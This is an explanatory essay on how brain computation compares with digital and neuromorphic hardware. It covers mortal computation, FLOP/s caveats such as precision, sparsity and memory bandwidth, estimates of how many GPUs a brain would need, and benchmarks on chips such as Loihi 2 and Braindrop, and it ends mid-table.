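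Suppose a circuit is meant to double a signal, but in one chip it multiplies by 1.6. A conventional manufacturer would have to correct the fault or throw the chip away. A chip that learns could learn a weight of 1.25, because 1.25 × 1.6 = 2. If you copy that weight to a chip whose circuit multiplies by 2.4, the second chip multiplies the signal by 3, which is 50% too much. A large network copied this way would have errors like this at every connection.

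The reason to accept this is energy. Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a later talk, says that digital computers need a lot of power and precise manufacturing so that different machines can run exactly the same model. A machine that learns what to do could instead use very low-power analog parts, whatever their quirks. (He doesn't say there how much energy this would save.)

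Such a machine needs a way to learn other than backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks. Backpropagation works backwards from an error in the output to find how much each weight contributed. This requires an accurate model of what every component did to the signal, which a mortal machine doesn't have. The forward-forward algorithm doesn't need this model, because each layer of the network adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones. But Hinton says backpropagation scales much better than any method yet found for analog hardware.

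A mortal machine can pass on its knowledge only by having a younger machine mimic its outputs, which Hinton calls slow and painful. At 4.7 bits per synapse, the minimum estimate by Bartol and colleagues, 10¹⁴ synapses hold roughly 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits. Two digital machines could transfer that much over a 100-gigabit-per-second link in about 80 minutes. A teacher conveying 100 bits a second, which is generous for speech, would need about 150,000 years. Pupils don't need a copy of every synapse, and they learn a great deal without a teacher, but very little of what one brain has learned can reach another directly.

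Digital machines can also pool what they learn. Thousands of copies of a model can each study different data, and then average the changes they would make to their weights. If copy *i* would change a certain weight by Δwᵢ, all N copies change it by

(Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δw_N) / N.

This works because each weight has the same function in every copy. Two people's synapses don't match up in this way. Hinton thinks this sharing is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

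These advantages changed his view of which kind of machine was more promising. In late 2022, according to a press report quoted in ArnoldIT's *Mortal Computation* (2022), he expected "a completely different type of computer", though not for a few years. In the later abstract, he concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge. That conclusion doesn't depend on the brain's speed, because a brain that performed a thousand times as many operations per second still couldn't copy its synapses into another brain.

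### A broader definition

In *Mortal Computation*, Ororbia and Friston (2023) use the term more broadly. For them, a mortal computer must sustain itself. It must have a boundary with its surroundings, needs such as not overheating, and a way to keep its vital variables within range. Its learning, inferences and structural changes must all serve a single mathematical objective, and its hardware and software must be designed together.

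Only the last condition is close to Hinton's idea, so the two definitions can classify the same machine differently. An analog chip that had learned to use its own quirks would be mortal by Hinton's definition, but not by Ororbia and Friston's if it did nothing to maintain itself. Their definition includes the homeostat, a device built by the cyberneticist Ross Ashby that tried different switch settings until its variables returned to their target range. But a technician could presumably copy the settings to a second homeostat, so the device would not be mortal by Hinton's definition.

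Ororbia and Friston suggest that AGI may need mortal computation, but their existing examples are weak evidence for this. They include small biological robots made from frog cells, and cultures of brain cells that have learned to play Pong. These show that living material can compute and maintain itself, but not that general intelligence requires a machine that does both.

Counting self-maintenance as part of the brain's computation could greatly raise an estimate of its operations per second, because we'd have to include much more of each cell's chemistry. Piccinini's account excludes self-maintenance, so pumping ions to keep a cell alive doesn't count. The compute needed to do the brain's tasks is the same under either definition, because a machine can review a paper without keeping any cells alive.

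It is also unclear how much of the energy saving depends on mortality. Ororbia and Friston attribute much of it to placing memory beside the processing, which doesn't in itself prevent anyone from copying the weights. A commenter on *Hinton* (2023), a forum post by "the gears to ascension", argued that mortal machines would have to be several orders of magnitude cheaper than ordinary ones to make up for the loss of copying. The poster mostly agreed, and thought that processing data where it is stored would be enough to get the benefits Hinton imagines.

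### Peak capacity and capacity in use

A GPU's rating is a peak, and programs usually run below it:

rate in use = peak rate × share of the peak that the program achieves.

If a program achieves 40% of the peak on a Rubin GPU rated at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The rest of the capacity is idle, often because the data hasn't arrived in time. (The program may also waste some of the operations it does perform, but that is a fault in the algorithm and doesn't show up in this calculation.)

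We could try to define a peak for the brain in the same way. If every neuron fired 100 times a second, the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would receive 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ spikes a second. At the usual estimate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second per neuron, the brain would be using 0.1% to 1% of that capacity.

But a brain couldn't sustain this peak. Lennie's energy calculation rules out an average anywhere near 100 spikes per second. If all the neurons fired as fast as they could, the result would be more like a seizure than rapid thought. An idle circuit in a GPU contributes nothing to the program, but a silent neuron may signal that something is absent, so we can't treat unfired spikes as spare capacity.

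We also don't know how much of the brain's ordinary activity to count as computation. Grace (2015), in *How AI timelines are estimated*, points out that if some firing did the computing and the rest only kept neurons ready, we wouldn't be able to tell. Grace considers this division implausible, but uses it to show how little we know about what the activity is for.

The usual figure of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second is therefore an estimate of activity in a working brain. It depends on the number of synapses and how often neurons fire, both of which change with learning. Learning adds and removes synapses, and it changes their strengths, which help determine firing rates. A program can't change the number of transistors in a GPU. Comparing the brain figure with a GPU's rating therefore compares capacity in use with peak capacity. If the Rubin GPU runs at 40% of its peak, its lead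 over the high end of the brain estimate falls from a factor of 4 to 1.6. This change is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain, but it would be much larger for a program poorly suited to the GPU.

Carlsmith's estimates assume a computer that uses all its FLOP/s, so they are best compared with the rate a program achieves rather than the rating on the data sheet.

### Brain-equivalent hardware with worse software

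Forecasters have often predicted hardware and software separately. Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* quotes Kurzweil's forecast that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's processing power by around 2020 and that people would largely have mastered the software for intelligence by 2029. On this view, we would have brain-equivalent hardware for some years before we had software as good as the brain's.

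"Worse" is hard to define here. We can compare two chess programs by running them on the same PC, but we can't take the brain's software out and run it on a GPU. It is also unclear what we would take out. A violinist who has practised for ten years has different synapses from a beginner. We could say the violinist has a better program on similar hardware or a better machine, depending on whether we count synapses as software or hardware.

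If we count only the strengths of synapses as software, the hardware includes wiring that already suits the brain's tasks, so part of what we'd call a good program on a computer is built in. If we count the wiring as software too, the hardware is 86 billion neurons with no particular connections, and the usual calculation has no synapse count to multiply.

Grace's article for AI Impacts describes how hardware and software can be traded off against each other. On a graph with hardware on one axis and software quality on the other, a curve joins all the combinations that perform equally well. In Go, for example, the strong program MoGo can match the weaker FatMan while running far fewer simulated games. Grace's data start at 64 simulations for MoGo and 1,024 for FatMan, though each of FatMan's simulations probably takes less hardware.

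Better software has greatly reduced the hardware needed to play strong chess. The supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The forum writer hippke writes in *Measuring hardware overhang* that a modern version of the program Stockfish reaches the same playing strength on a PC processor from 1994. Hippke estimates that modern chess algorithms need about a hundredth of the compute that older ones did.

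If general intelligence is similar, the first human-level AI could use much more or much less hardware than a brain. But if it takes a huge improvement in software to save a little hardware, most workable designs will need roughly the same amount of hardware, and the brain's might be a good guide to it. Grace knew of no strong evidence either way. Grace's follow-up post (2015) describes the extremes. The brain might use easy ideas that people will find once they have enough hardware, or it might use undiscovered algorithms that we could replace only with a vast amount of hardware.

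The graph requires a measure of software quality, and there may not be one. AI Impacts' *Research topic* lists this among the ways the framework could fail, along with the possibility that performance depends heavily on training data or on details of the particular software. In Hippke's chess results, for example, neural-network programs lose more strength on slow machines than classical programs do, so which program is better could depend on the machine.

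We can still measure how much computation various AI systems need for a task. But although we know how well the brain performs, we can't give it a separate position on either axis of the graph.

### Copying the knowledge, or doing without it

One reply is that the brain does have software, but we can't read it. Carlsmith counts trained models as software, even though nobody writes them by hand. Kleiner identifies two ways to understand mortal computation. It could be ordinary computation that no outside programmer fully knows, in which case the reply is right. Or it could be a different kind of computation that breaks some of the rules ordinary programs follow. Then even a complete record of the hardware might not give us a program in the usual sense.

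The weights on current analog chips can be difficult to read, but reading them is possible. Engineers usually train a network on ordinary computers, then write its weights to the chip, checking each one as they go. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026) observes that a weight can be written accurately only if it can be read accurately. Its experiments estimate the weights from the chip's outputs, both with an ideal model of the circuit and with one that allows for interference and voltage drops. Even on these chips, reading a weight requires a model of the hardware around it. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) describes other brain-inspired chips that learn on the device. If they learn to rely on quirks that nobody has modelled, their weights will be much harder to separate from the hardware.

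One could also train a second network to imitate the first. Hinton presents this as a poor substitute for copying, but "the gears to ascension" argues that it could reproduce a brain's behaviour quite well, especially if combined with a scan of the brain's structure. Nobody has tried this with a human brain. As with the virtual fish, success would show how much compute is enough for the imitation, but not how many operations the original performed.

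Task-equivalent compute, though, doesn't require a machine to imitate a particular brain, and there is a mathematical reason to expect that a machine can do the brain's tasks even though the brain has no separate software. Ulmann and colleagues describe a proof that an idealised analog computer and a digital one can compute exactly the same functions of real numbers within a bounded range. An analog machine can do more only if it has infinitely precise numbers, and it loses that advantage if its results must hold up under small disturbances. The proof applies to a mathematical model, not brain tissue, and it doesn't establish how many FLOP/s a brain's tasks need. But it does mean that noisy analog signals alone don't make a task impossible for digital computers.

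Copying still makes a large difference to the total cost of many machines. Let T be the computation needed to train one machine, and R the computation it performs over its working life. For N machines,

- digital total = T + N × R
- mortal total = N × (T + R), if each machine learns from scratch.

Carlsmith's image classifier took about 10¹⁹ FLOPs to train, and that training is needed only once even if the classifier is copied to ten thousand digital machines. Ten thousand mortal machines that learned equally efficiently would need the equivalent of 10²³ FLOPs in total, although learning from each other could reduce this.

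## What does a FLOP/s figure leave out?

A FLOP/s figure leaves out how precise the numbers are, how many of them are zero, and how quickly the machine can fetch them from memory. These omissions matter even when we compare two digital computers, where a FLOP is well defined. They can change the number of chips we'd need to match a brain from one to thousands.

### Number formats

A FLOP/s figure leaves out the precision of the numbers. A computer stores a floating point number in binary as a sign, an exponent and some digits. The standard 64-bit format uses 1 bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the digits, which is enough for about 16 decimal digits. A multiplication counts as one FLOP in any format, but it takes far less circuitry in shorter formats, which keep fewer digits. As in long multiplication by hand, numbers with half as many digits need only about a quarter as many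 single-digit products.

NVIDIA rates its Rubin GPU separately for each format:

| Format | π, to the nearest value available | Rated FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 3.141592653589793 | 3.3 × 10¹³ |
| 32-bit | 3.1415927 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 16-bit | 3.140625 | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 8-bit | 3.25 | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ |
| 4-bit | 3 | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ |

(There are several 8-bit formats, and the π in the table is for one of the more precise ones. A 4-bit number has only 15 possible values, so NVIDIA's format gives each small group of numbers a shared scale factor.)

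The chip is about a thousand times faster at 4 bits than at 64. The high end of the usual brain calculation is 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the chip is 30 times slower than that at 64 bits and 35 times faster at 4 bits. Most estimates of the precision of synapses and neurons are below 8 bits, so the lower-precision ratings are probably fairer for running a finished model.

A chip's FLOP/s rating can vary with the operation even when the number format is the same. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* lists 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for multiplying matrices of 64-bit numbers on the same chip, six times the general 64-bit rating.

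### Dense and sparse arithmetic

A GPU gets most of its speed from circuits that multiply blocks of numbers at once. A zero in the block takes as much time as any other number, unless the zeros fall in a pattern that the hardware can skip. NVIDIA rates Rubin at 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for sparse 4-bit arithmetic, only 1.4 times its rating for dense 4-bit arithmetic. In a brain, very few synapses receive a spike in any one millisecond, and nobody can say in advance which ones will.

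A program can avoid the zeros by storing only the other entries, along with their positions. Take a matrix with a thousand rows and a thousand columns, in which 1% of the entries are not zero. Multiplying it by a list of a thousand numbers takes 2 million FLOPs the dense way and 20,000 the sparse way. But the sparse program has to look up 10,000 positions and fetch numbers from all over memory, so it performs far fewer FLOPs per second. It finishes first only if

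share of entries that are not zero < sparse speed / dense speed.

If the chip handles scattered numbers at a hundredth of its dense speed, the two programs in this example tie.

### Two tests of the same supercomputers

Supercomputer rankings show the effect of memory. In its latest list, from November, TOP500 (2026) again ranks the Chinese machine LineShine first, at 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That score comes from LINPACK, a test of solving a huge set of simultaneous equations with 64-bit numbers. LineShine also ranks first in the world on HPCG, another test that involves solving equations, but its score there is 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a hundredth as much.

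| Machine | LINPACK, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | HPCG, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | HPCG as a share of LINPACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.1 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |

The gap comes from how often the machine can reuse a number once it has fetched it. In LINPACK, nearly every equation involves every unknown. A set of n equations has n² coefficients and takes about ⅔n³ FLOPs to solve, so with a million equations there are more than 600,000 FLOPs for each coefficient. In HPCG, each equation involves at most 27 unknowns, as when the temperature at a point depends only on the points around it. Each pass through the equations uses a coefficient for one multiplication and one addition, and then the processor has to wait for the next one. Roughly,

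speed achieved ≤ the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × FLOPs per byte fetched),

where memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the machine can fetch each second.

Fugaku, a Japanese machine whose processors have fast memory relative to their arithmetic speed, has only a quarter of El Capitan's LINPACK score, but in TOP500's HPCG ranking it comes within a tenth of El Capitan and beats Frontier. Precision can also change the order, so whether El Capitan or LineShine is faster depends on the job. On a test that allows shorter number formats, TOP500 lists El Capitan at 1.67 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and LineShine at less than half that. LineShine lacks special circuits for low-precision arithmetic, and machines that have them pull far ahead when precision drops, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign*.

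The same formula applies to a single AI chip. Rubin can fetch 1.92 × 10¹³ bytes a second. If a program uses each 16-bit weight for one multiplication and one addition, it performs one FLOP per byte, so the chip can't exceed 1.92 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 0.5% of its rating. To reach its rated 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the program has to use each weight about 200 times per fetch. Companies that run language models get much of this reuse by processing many people's requests together. A program that simulates one brain can't do this because it has only one set of spikes to process at a time.

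### How many graphics cards would a brain need?

These limits apply to Steven Byrnes's suggestion that AGI could run on an RTX 4090 gaming card. In a comment, Jacob Cannell accepts Byrnes's figure of about 10¹⁴ spikes arriving at synapses per second, but denies it follows that a card rated at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could handle them.

Cannell estimates that running the brain's network as dense arithmetic would take 10¹⁷ operations per second. He says that connections in the cortex are at least ten times sparser than a full matrix, even locally, so a matrix for 10¹⁴ synapses would have 10¹⁵ entries, mostly zeros, all updated 100 times a second.

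The multiplication is right. The factor of a thousand combines a factor of ten for connections that don't exist and a factor of a hundred for synapses that exist but have received no spike. Both inputs are open to question. The factor of ten assumes that the programmer can divide the brain into patches in which a neuron connects to a tenth of the others. That may not work for long-distance connections, and Cannell says the cerebellum would be worse. He doesn't explain why he chose 100 updates a second. With an update every millisecond, the total would be 10¹⁸.

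Cannell then argues that memory bandwidth would limit the card anyway. With a single brain, the card has only one list of inputs to multiply by the matrix, so it uses each matrix value only once per fetch, and each operation needs about one byte from memory. The card can fetch 10¹² bytes per second, so 10¹⁴ operations per second would take 100 cards.

This calculation is for a different program, one in which the cards fetch only the synapses that have received a spike. Fetching the whole dense matrix 100 times a second would require moving 10¹⁷ bytes a second, which would take 100,000 cards. The sparse program also needs an address for the neuron each synapse leads to. A full address among 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so a synapse with a one-byte weight takes nearly six bytes in total, and the program needs more than 500 cards instead of 100. Shorter addresses for nearby neurons would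 reduce that number.

A bigger problem with the figure of 100 cards is that they couldn't hold the synapses. Carlsmith makes this comparison for the V100. A single V100 reaches 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but storing 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses at one byte each would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 of them. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so storing even 10¹⁴ synapses would take over 4,000 cards.

The requirements for 10¹⁴ synapses that receive a total of 10¹⁴ spikes a second therefore come out very differently:

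| Requirement | RTX 4090 cards | Rubin GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at the rated speed | 1.2 | 0.025 |
| 10¹⁷ dense FLOP/s at the rated speed | 1,200 | 25 |
| Fetching one byte per spike | 100 | 5 |
| Storing one byte per synapse | 4,200 | 350 |

Rubin is much faster than the older card and has twelve times the memory, but storage is still the hardest requirement to meet. Another commenter, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models, came to the same conclusion with different inputs, assuming 68 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections that need updating every millisecond. Seventeen of NVIDIA's H100 chips could do the arithmetic at full speed, but storing the weights would take about 850.

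### Does a machine need all those synapses?

Byrnes answers that a machine doesn't have to copy the brain's wiring neuron by neuron. He thinks an adult brain stores only about 10 gigabytes of information, a figure he gets partly by comparing what people know with what language models store. The RTX 4090 could hold that much and read all of it 100 times a second. He thinks this is very likely enough, because people often need a hint to remember something, which suggests that the brain doesn't search all of its memory for each thought.

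Ten gigabytes spread over 10¹⁴ synapses is less than a thousandth of a bit per synapse. The minimum estimate for the strength of a synapse, 4.7 bits, is about 6,000 times higher. Both figures can be right, because the first is for useful information and the second is for how finely a synapse's strength is set. Some of the gap could be redundancy, but storing every bit three times to guard against errors, as a memory chip might, would explain only a factor of three. Byrnes's clearest example of greater duplication is the visual cortex, where hundreds of thousands of small patches probably each have to learn separately to detect edges, while a program can store one edge detector and use it everywhere. He admits that the visual cortex is only 18% of the neocortex and that he has no comparably clear explanation for most of the rest. For other areas, he suggests that a piece of information may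 need a synapse for each of the many calculations that use it.

Cannell replies that the amount of information has nothing to do with the size of an efficient circuit, because compressed information takes more work to use. He gives the example of neural networks that store a three-dimensional scene compactly. The program has to use every parameter to find the colour of one point. With a larger, sparser data structure, it can go almost directly to the right entry.

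This trade-off applies to some kinds of compression but not others. Suppose a program applies an edge detector with 100 weights at a million places in an image. It performs 100 million multiplications whether it stores one copy of the detector or a million. Storing one copy takes 100 weights instead of 100 million, and the program uses each weight a million times, which is ideal for a GPU. So Byrnes is right where the brain repeats the same circuit. For miscellaneous facts and skills, neither of them shows how far the brain's synapses could be compressed or how much extra arithmetic the compressed version would need.

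Byrnes also thinks a program could replace the neurons with something simpler. On one theory, the cortex represents each thing by a small, random set of active neurons. A computer could instead give each thing a serial number and look up what follows from it in a table. This would save a lot of memory and arithmetic if the sets serve only as labels. But if similar things have overlapping sets, and the brain uses the overlap to generalise from one to another, serial numbers would lose that information. Byrnes says nobody really knows what these circuits do.

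Cannell's hardware figures are for running the brain's own network. He relies on his claim about efficient circuits to argue that any machine able to do the brain's tasks would need a network as large. Byrnes's argument relies on a program that nobody has written. He lists memory among his own main doubts about the single card, and in later corrections he considers 100 gigabytes instead of 10. That much would fit on one Rubin GPU but not on an RTX 4090.

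### Wiring, look-up and waiting

Memory isn't the only thing missing from the count. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, lists several other factors that could matter:

- how a processor gets access to memory
- fan-in and fan-out, the numbers of connections into and out of each unit
- how much storage and processing happen in the same place
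- the complexity of the brain's three-dimensional wiring
- how much work goes on in parallel, and how local processors coordinate it

A logic gate typically has a handful of inputs, while a neuron can have thousands. Marblestone also suggests that much of the brain's hardware might be devoted to storing memories and looking them up. The brain keeps its long-term memory where it does its processing, but a conventional computer might need many extra operations to locate a stored value, fetch it and update it. If so, setting memory aside and counting only FLOPs could miss a large part of what the brain's tissue is for. (AI Impacts has tried comparing brains and computers by communication instead, using traversed edges per second, which measures how fast a machine can follow the links in a network.)

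A rate also doesn't tell us how long we'll have to wait for an answer. Suppose a job has a million steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. A chip that completes a billion steps a second could finish in a millisecond. Neurons that take five milliseconds per step would need well over an hour, and adding more neurons wouldn't help. Most jobs are a mixture. If a share s of the work has to run in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among N processors, then

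speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

When s is 1%, even a million processors can't finish the job more than 100 times faster than one of them could alone.

The time each step takes limits the brain more than it limits a chip. At five milliseconds per step, anything a person does in half a second takes at most 100 sequential steps, so there must be a highly parallel way to do it. A six-hour mathematics exam allows about 4 million sequential steps, so a machine might have to work through long chains of reasoning in order, however many FLOP/s it has.

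Chips have their own delays, though. If a simulation runs in real time on 350 GPUs and updates its neurons every millisecond, spikes have to get from one GPU to another within about that time. More bandwidth lets the GPUs send more data at once, but it doesn't make the first byte arrive sooner.

### A fuller specification

A useful specification would state at least the precision, sparsity, memory size, memory bandwidth and delay, along with the number of operations per second. For an event-driven program that models every neuron and synapse, and stores each weight in one byte, it might look like this:

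| Quantity | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Operations | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ additions a second, plus the work of updating the neurons |
| Precision | 8 bits, if Carlsmith's guess is right |
| Sparsity | Between one synapse in 10,000 and one in 1,000 active in each millisecond, in no fixed pattern |
| Memory size | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bytes, plus addresses |
| Memory bandwidth | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bytes a second, plus addresses |
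| Delay | About a millisecond for a spike to reach another chip |

The dense version of the same network would need ten times the memory for its weights and at least a hundred times as many operations, but it would not need to store addresses. Nobody can yet fill in the table for the kind of machine Byrnes proposes, which would do the brain's tasks by some other method.

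## What do brain-inspired chips show?

Brain-inspired chips show that hardware can do some kinds of sparse work with very little energy, but they provide little evidence about how much computation the brain's tasks need. These chips, also called neuromorphic chips, imitate a few features of neural tissue, usually spikes and memory placed beside the processing, and leave out nearly all of its chemistry. The largest systems have more than a billion artificial neurons. One of them can perform as many synaptic operations a second as the usual estimate for a human brain, but nobody has made it do what a brain does.

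### From analog circuits to digital spikes

Carver Mead, an engineer at Caltech, pioneered neuromorphic circuits in the 1980s. *Neuromorphic Engineering* (Mead, 2022) says the aim was to build low-power chips that would analyse sensory signals in real time, as animals do. The early circuits were analog. At very low voltages, the current through a transistor depends exponentially on the voltage that controls it. The current through a membrane's ion channels behaves somewhat similarly, so a few transistors could imitate a patch of neuron.

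Mead's argument for such designs is mostly about the energy it takes to move data. He estimates that digital systems built around 2010 lost a factor of more than 1,000 in energy efficiency because most of the energy went into charging the wires between transistors. Sending a signal off the chip takes at least another thousand times as much energy.

Analog chips are hard to program, though. Small transistors differ from one another, and their behaviour changes with temperature, so every copy of a chip needs its own settings. (Hinton's mortal computers would exploit this variation.) Several large systems therefore use digital circuits, including IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi and Loihi 2. Braindrop, a small research chip, has analog neurons that send each other digital spikes.

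On a digital chip such as Loihi 2, a spike goes through roughly these steps:

1. A neuron's voltage, which is a number in memory, crosses its threshold. The core that holds the neuron sends a short message to the cores that hold its targets.
2. Each receiving core looks up the neuron's synapses in its own memory.
3. For each synapse, the core adds the weight to the target neuron's total input.
4. At the next time step, the core uses the total to update the target's voltage, and sends a new message if the voltage has crossed the threshold.

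Like an event-driven program, the chip does nothing for a synapse that receives no spike, so it saves work when few neurons are active.

### What a synaptic operation is on a chip

Makers of neuromorphic chips usually report synaptic operations per second, because the chips mostly look up and add weights. A FLOP count would be useless for Loihi 2, because its neurons use fixed-point numbers. A synaptic operation is also less flexible than a FLOP, because it adds a stored weight to a neuron's input, whereas a FLOP can combine any two numbers. In *Adding numbers with spiking neural circuits on neuromorphic hardware* (2025), adding two numbers on Loihi 2 required specially designed circuits of spiking neurons.

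A synaptic operation on a brain-inspired chip differs from a biological synaptic event. The chip normally leaves out the random release of transmitter, the chemistry that follows, and any lasting change in the synapse. It may or may not imitate how the response rises and fades.

Neckar, Fok and colleagues (2018), in *Braindrop*, point out that the meaning of a synaptic operation varies with the chip's design. TrueNorth's synapses have one-bit weights, for example, while Braindrop's have eight-bit weights. The paper reports Braindrop's energy use per "equivalent synaptic operation", but the chip doesn't perform most of these operations. If each of 1,024 neurons connected to every neuron in another group of 1,024, each spike would take 1,024 additions. Braindrop instead summarises the first group's activity in, say, 16 numbers and passes those to the second group, so a spike takes 16 additions.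 Neckar and colleagues work out how many operations per second the fully connected network would need for the same signal-to-noise ratio, and divide Braindrop's power by that number. In a typical configuration, this gives 381 femtojoules (381 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per equivalent operation.

### From femtojoules to watts

We can multiply this figure by an estimate of the brain's synaptic operations:

- 381 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules × 10¹⁴ operations per second = 38 watts
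- 381 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules × 10¹⁵ operations per second = 381 watts

The brain uses about 20 watts. Braindrop's technology would use under 4 watts at 10¹³ operations per second, the low end of the usual calculation, so it seems to be already close to the brain's efficiency and may even be ahead of it. TrueNorth needs 26 picojoules per operation, 68 times as much as Braindrop, and would use 2,600 to 26,000 watts at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second.

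The trouble is that the brain's 20 watts pays for everything the brain does, while 381 femtojoules pays for one kind of operation in favourable conditions. For a start, it excludes the power that the chip draws when idle. Braindrop has 4,096 neurons and should have drawn about 0.12 milliwatts at rest. It actually drew 6, probably because of a fault in a part from the manufacturer. It would take 21 million such chips to hold 86 billion neurons. Their idle power would be about 2,500 watts as designed, or 126,000 watts as measured. (Larger chips might need less per neuron.)

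The sum also leaves out long-distance communication. Braindrop's test networks fit on a 0.65-square-millimetre chip, but a brain-sized network would cover many chips. Based on Mead's estimate of the energy needed to send a signal off a chip, even a small share of spikes travelling between chips could use more energy than all the local operations.

Neckar and colleagues found that most of Braindrop's advantage over TrueNorth comes from reading fewer bits from memory. Braindrop reads few bits because it replaces a large table of weights with a small set of numbers. If the brain's connections can't be compressed this way, a chip would have to store and read far more bits, and the operations in the sum would not be equivalent to the brain's, even as arithmetic.

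Learning is missing too. An ordinary computer works out Braindrop's weights beforehand, while a brain changes its synapses within the same 20 watts.

### The largest systems

Intel's Hala Point, at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven. In 2025, Zhejiang University in China unveiled Darwin Monkey, which has 960 of the university's Darwin 3 chips. The figures below come from Intel and from insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025).

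| | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | up to 1.15 billion | 128 billion | about 110 | up to 2,600 W |
| Darwin Monkey | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 50 | about 2,000 W |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 1,000 to 10,000 | about 20 W |

Intel rates Hala Point at more than 3.8 × 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second with 8-bit weights, well within the usual range for a human brain. But it has less than a hundredth of the brain's synapses, even by the lowest estimate, so it can reach that rate only by using each synapse about 3,000 times a second, while the average synapse in a brain receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second. At full power, Hala Point uses 6.8 picojoules per operation at its rated speed, 18 times Braindrop's figure. The higher figure is fairer for a large machine because it includes the energy for communication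 and idle circuits.

Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* describes Darwin Monkey as roughly on par with a macaque's brain. The comparison is weak because each artificial neuron has only about 50 synapses. According to TechBriefly's *Zhejiang engineers build brain like computer with 960 chips* (2025), Zhejiang University reports that the system has generated content, reasoned logically and done mathematics. These tasks are not evidence that it works like a monkey's brain, since ordinary computers can do all of them and macaques can't do any.

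The newest large system has 656,640 cores and uses SpiNNaker2 technology. Peddie (2026), in *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich*, reports that the company Sparxity, formerly SpiNNcloud, has installed it at a German supercomputing centre. The company is promoting it for sparse equations, optimisation and machine learning rather than for the number of neurons it can simulate. *Solving Sparse Finite Element Problems on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025) reports similar work on Loihi 2, in which researchers spread a standard type of engineering calculation over 32 chips.

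Neuron counts are also a poor guide to what a chip can hold. Neckar and colleagues write that TrueNorth, with a million neurons, could at first run a network of only 629 neurons of the kind Braindrop uses. Later work raised this to 11,947, but still used 88 TrueNorth neurons for each neuron in the network. A fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, is within the nominal capacity of one Loihi 2 chip (a million neurons and 120 million synapses), but the simulation in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) took 12 chips.

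### The same job on a spiking chip and a GPU

A fair comparison of two chips would give them the same task, require the same accuracy, and use good software on both. Few published tests do all three.

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to run on the Loihi 2 chip. The model is very small by current standards, and each of its weights is either zero or plus or minus a fixed value. Reducing its precision to suit the chip didn't lower its average score on six language tests. The team then compared the adapted model with the original on an H100 GPU, with one user at a time. The Loihi 2 figures are estimates from a preliminary version.

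| Job | Loihi 2 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing: tokens per second | 41.5 | about 13 |
| Writing: millijoules per token | 405 | about 10,000 |
| Reading a 500-token text: tokens per second | 6,632 | 11,400 |
| Reading a 500-token text: millijoules per token | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| Reading a 16,000-token text: tokens per second | 6,632 | 84,600 |
| Reading a 16,000-token text: millijoules per token | 3.7 | 0.9 |

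When the model writes, it produces tokens (words or parts of words) one after another, and Loihi 2 uses about a twenty-fifth as much energy as the GPU. When the model reads a long text, the GPU can process many tokens together and uses a quarter as much energy as Loihi 2.

The H100's result for writing seems to understate what the chip can do. It can fetch at least 2 × 10¹² bytes a second, enough to read all the model's weights more than 2,000 times a second, yet it produced only 13 tokens a second. Most of the time must have gone to something else, probably the overhead of starting many small operations. *A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2* (2025) found this problem with small spiking networks on another NVIDIA device, where each operation took about 10 microseconds to launch. Better software or more users at once would greatly improve the GPU's result.

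*Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (Kasenbacher, Ruepp and Ecke, 2026) compares Loihi 2, a neuromorphic chip, with an RTX A6000 GPU on a task that should suit neuromorphic hardware. The program has to rebuild an image from as few small patterns as possible. Units that represent similar patterns suppress each other, and a penalty controls how many units stay active. Each chip ran 1,000 rounds of the same algorithm on the same images.

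| Test | Time, Loihi 2 | Time, GPU | Energy, Loihi 2 | Energy, GPU |
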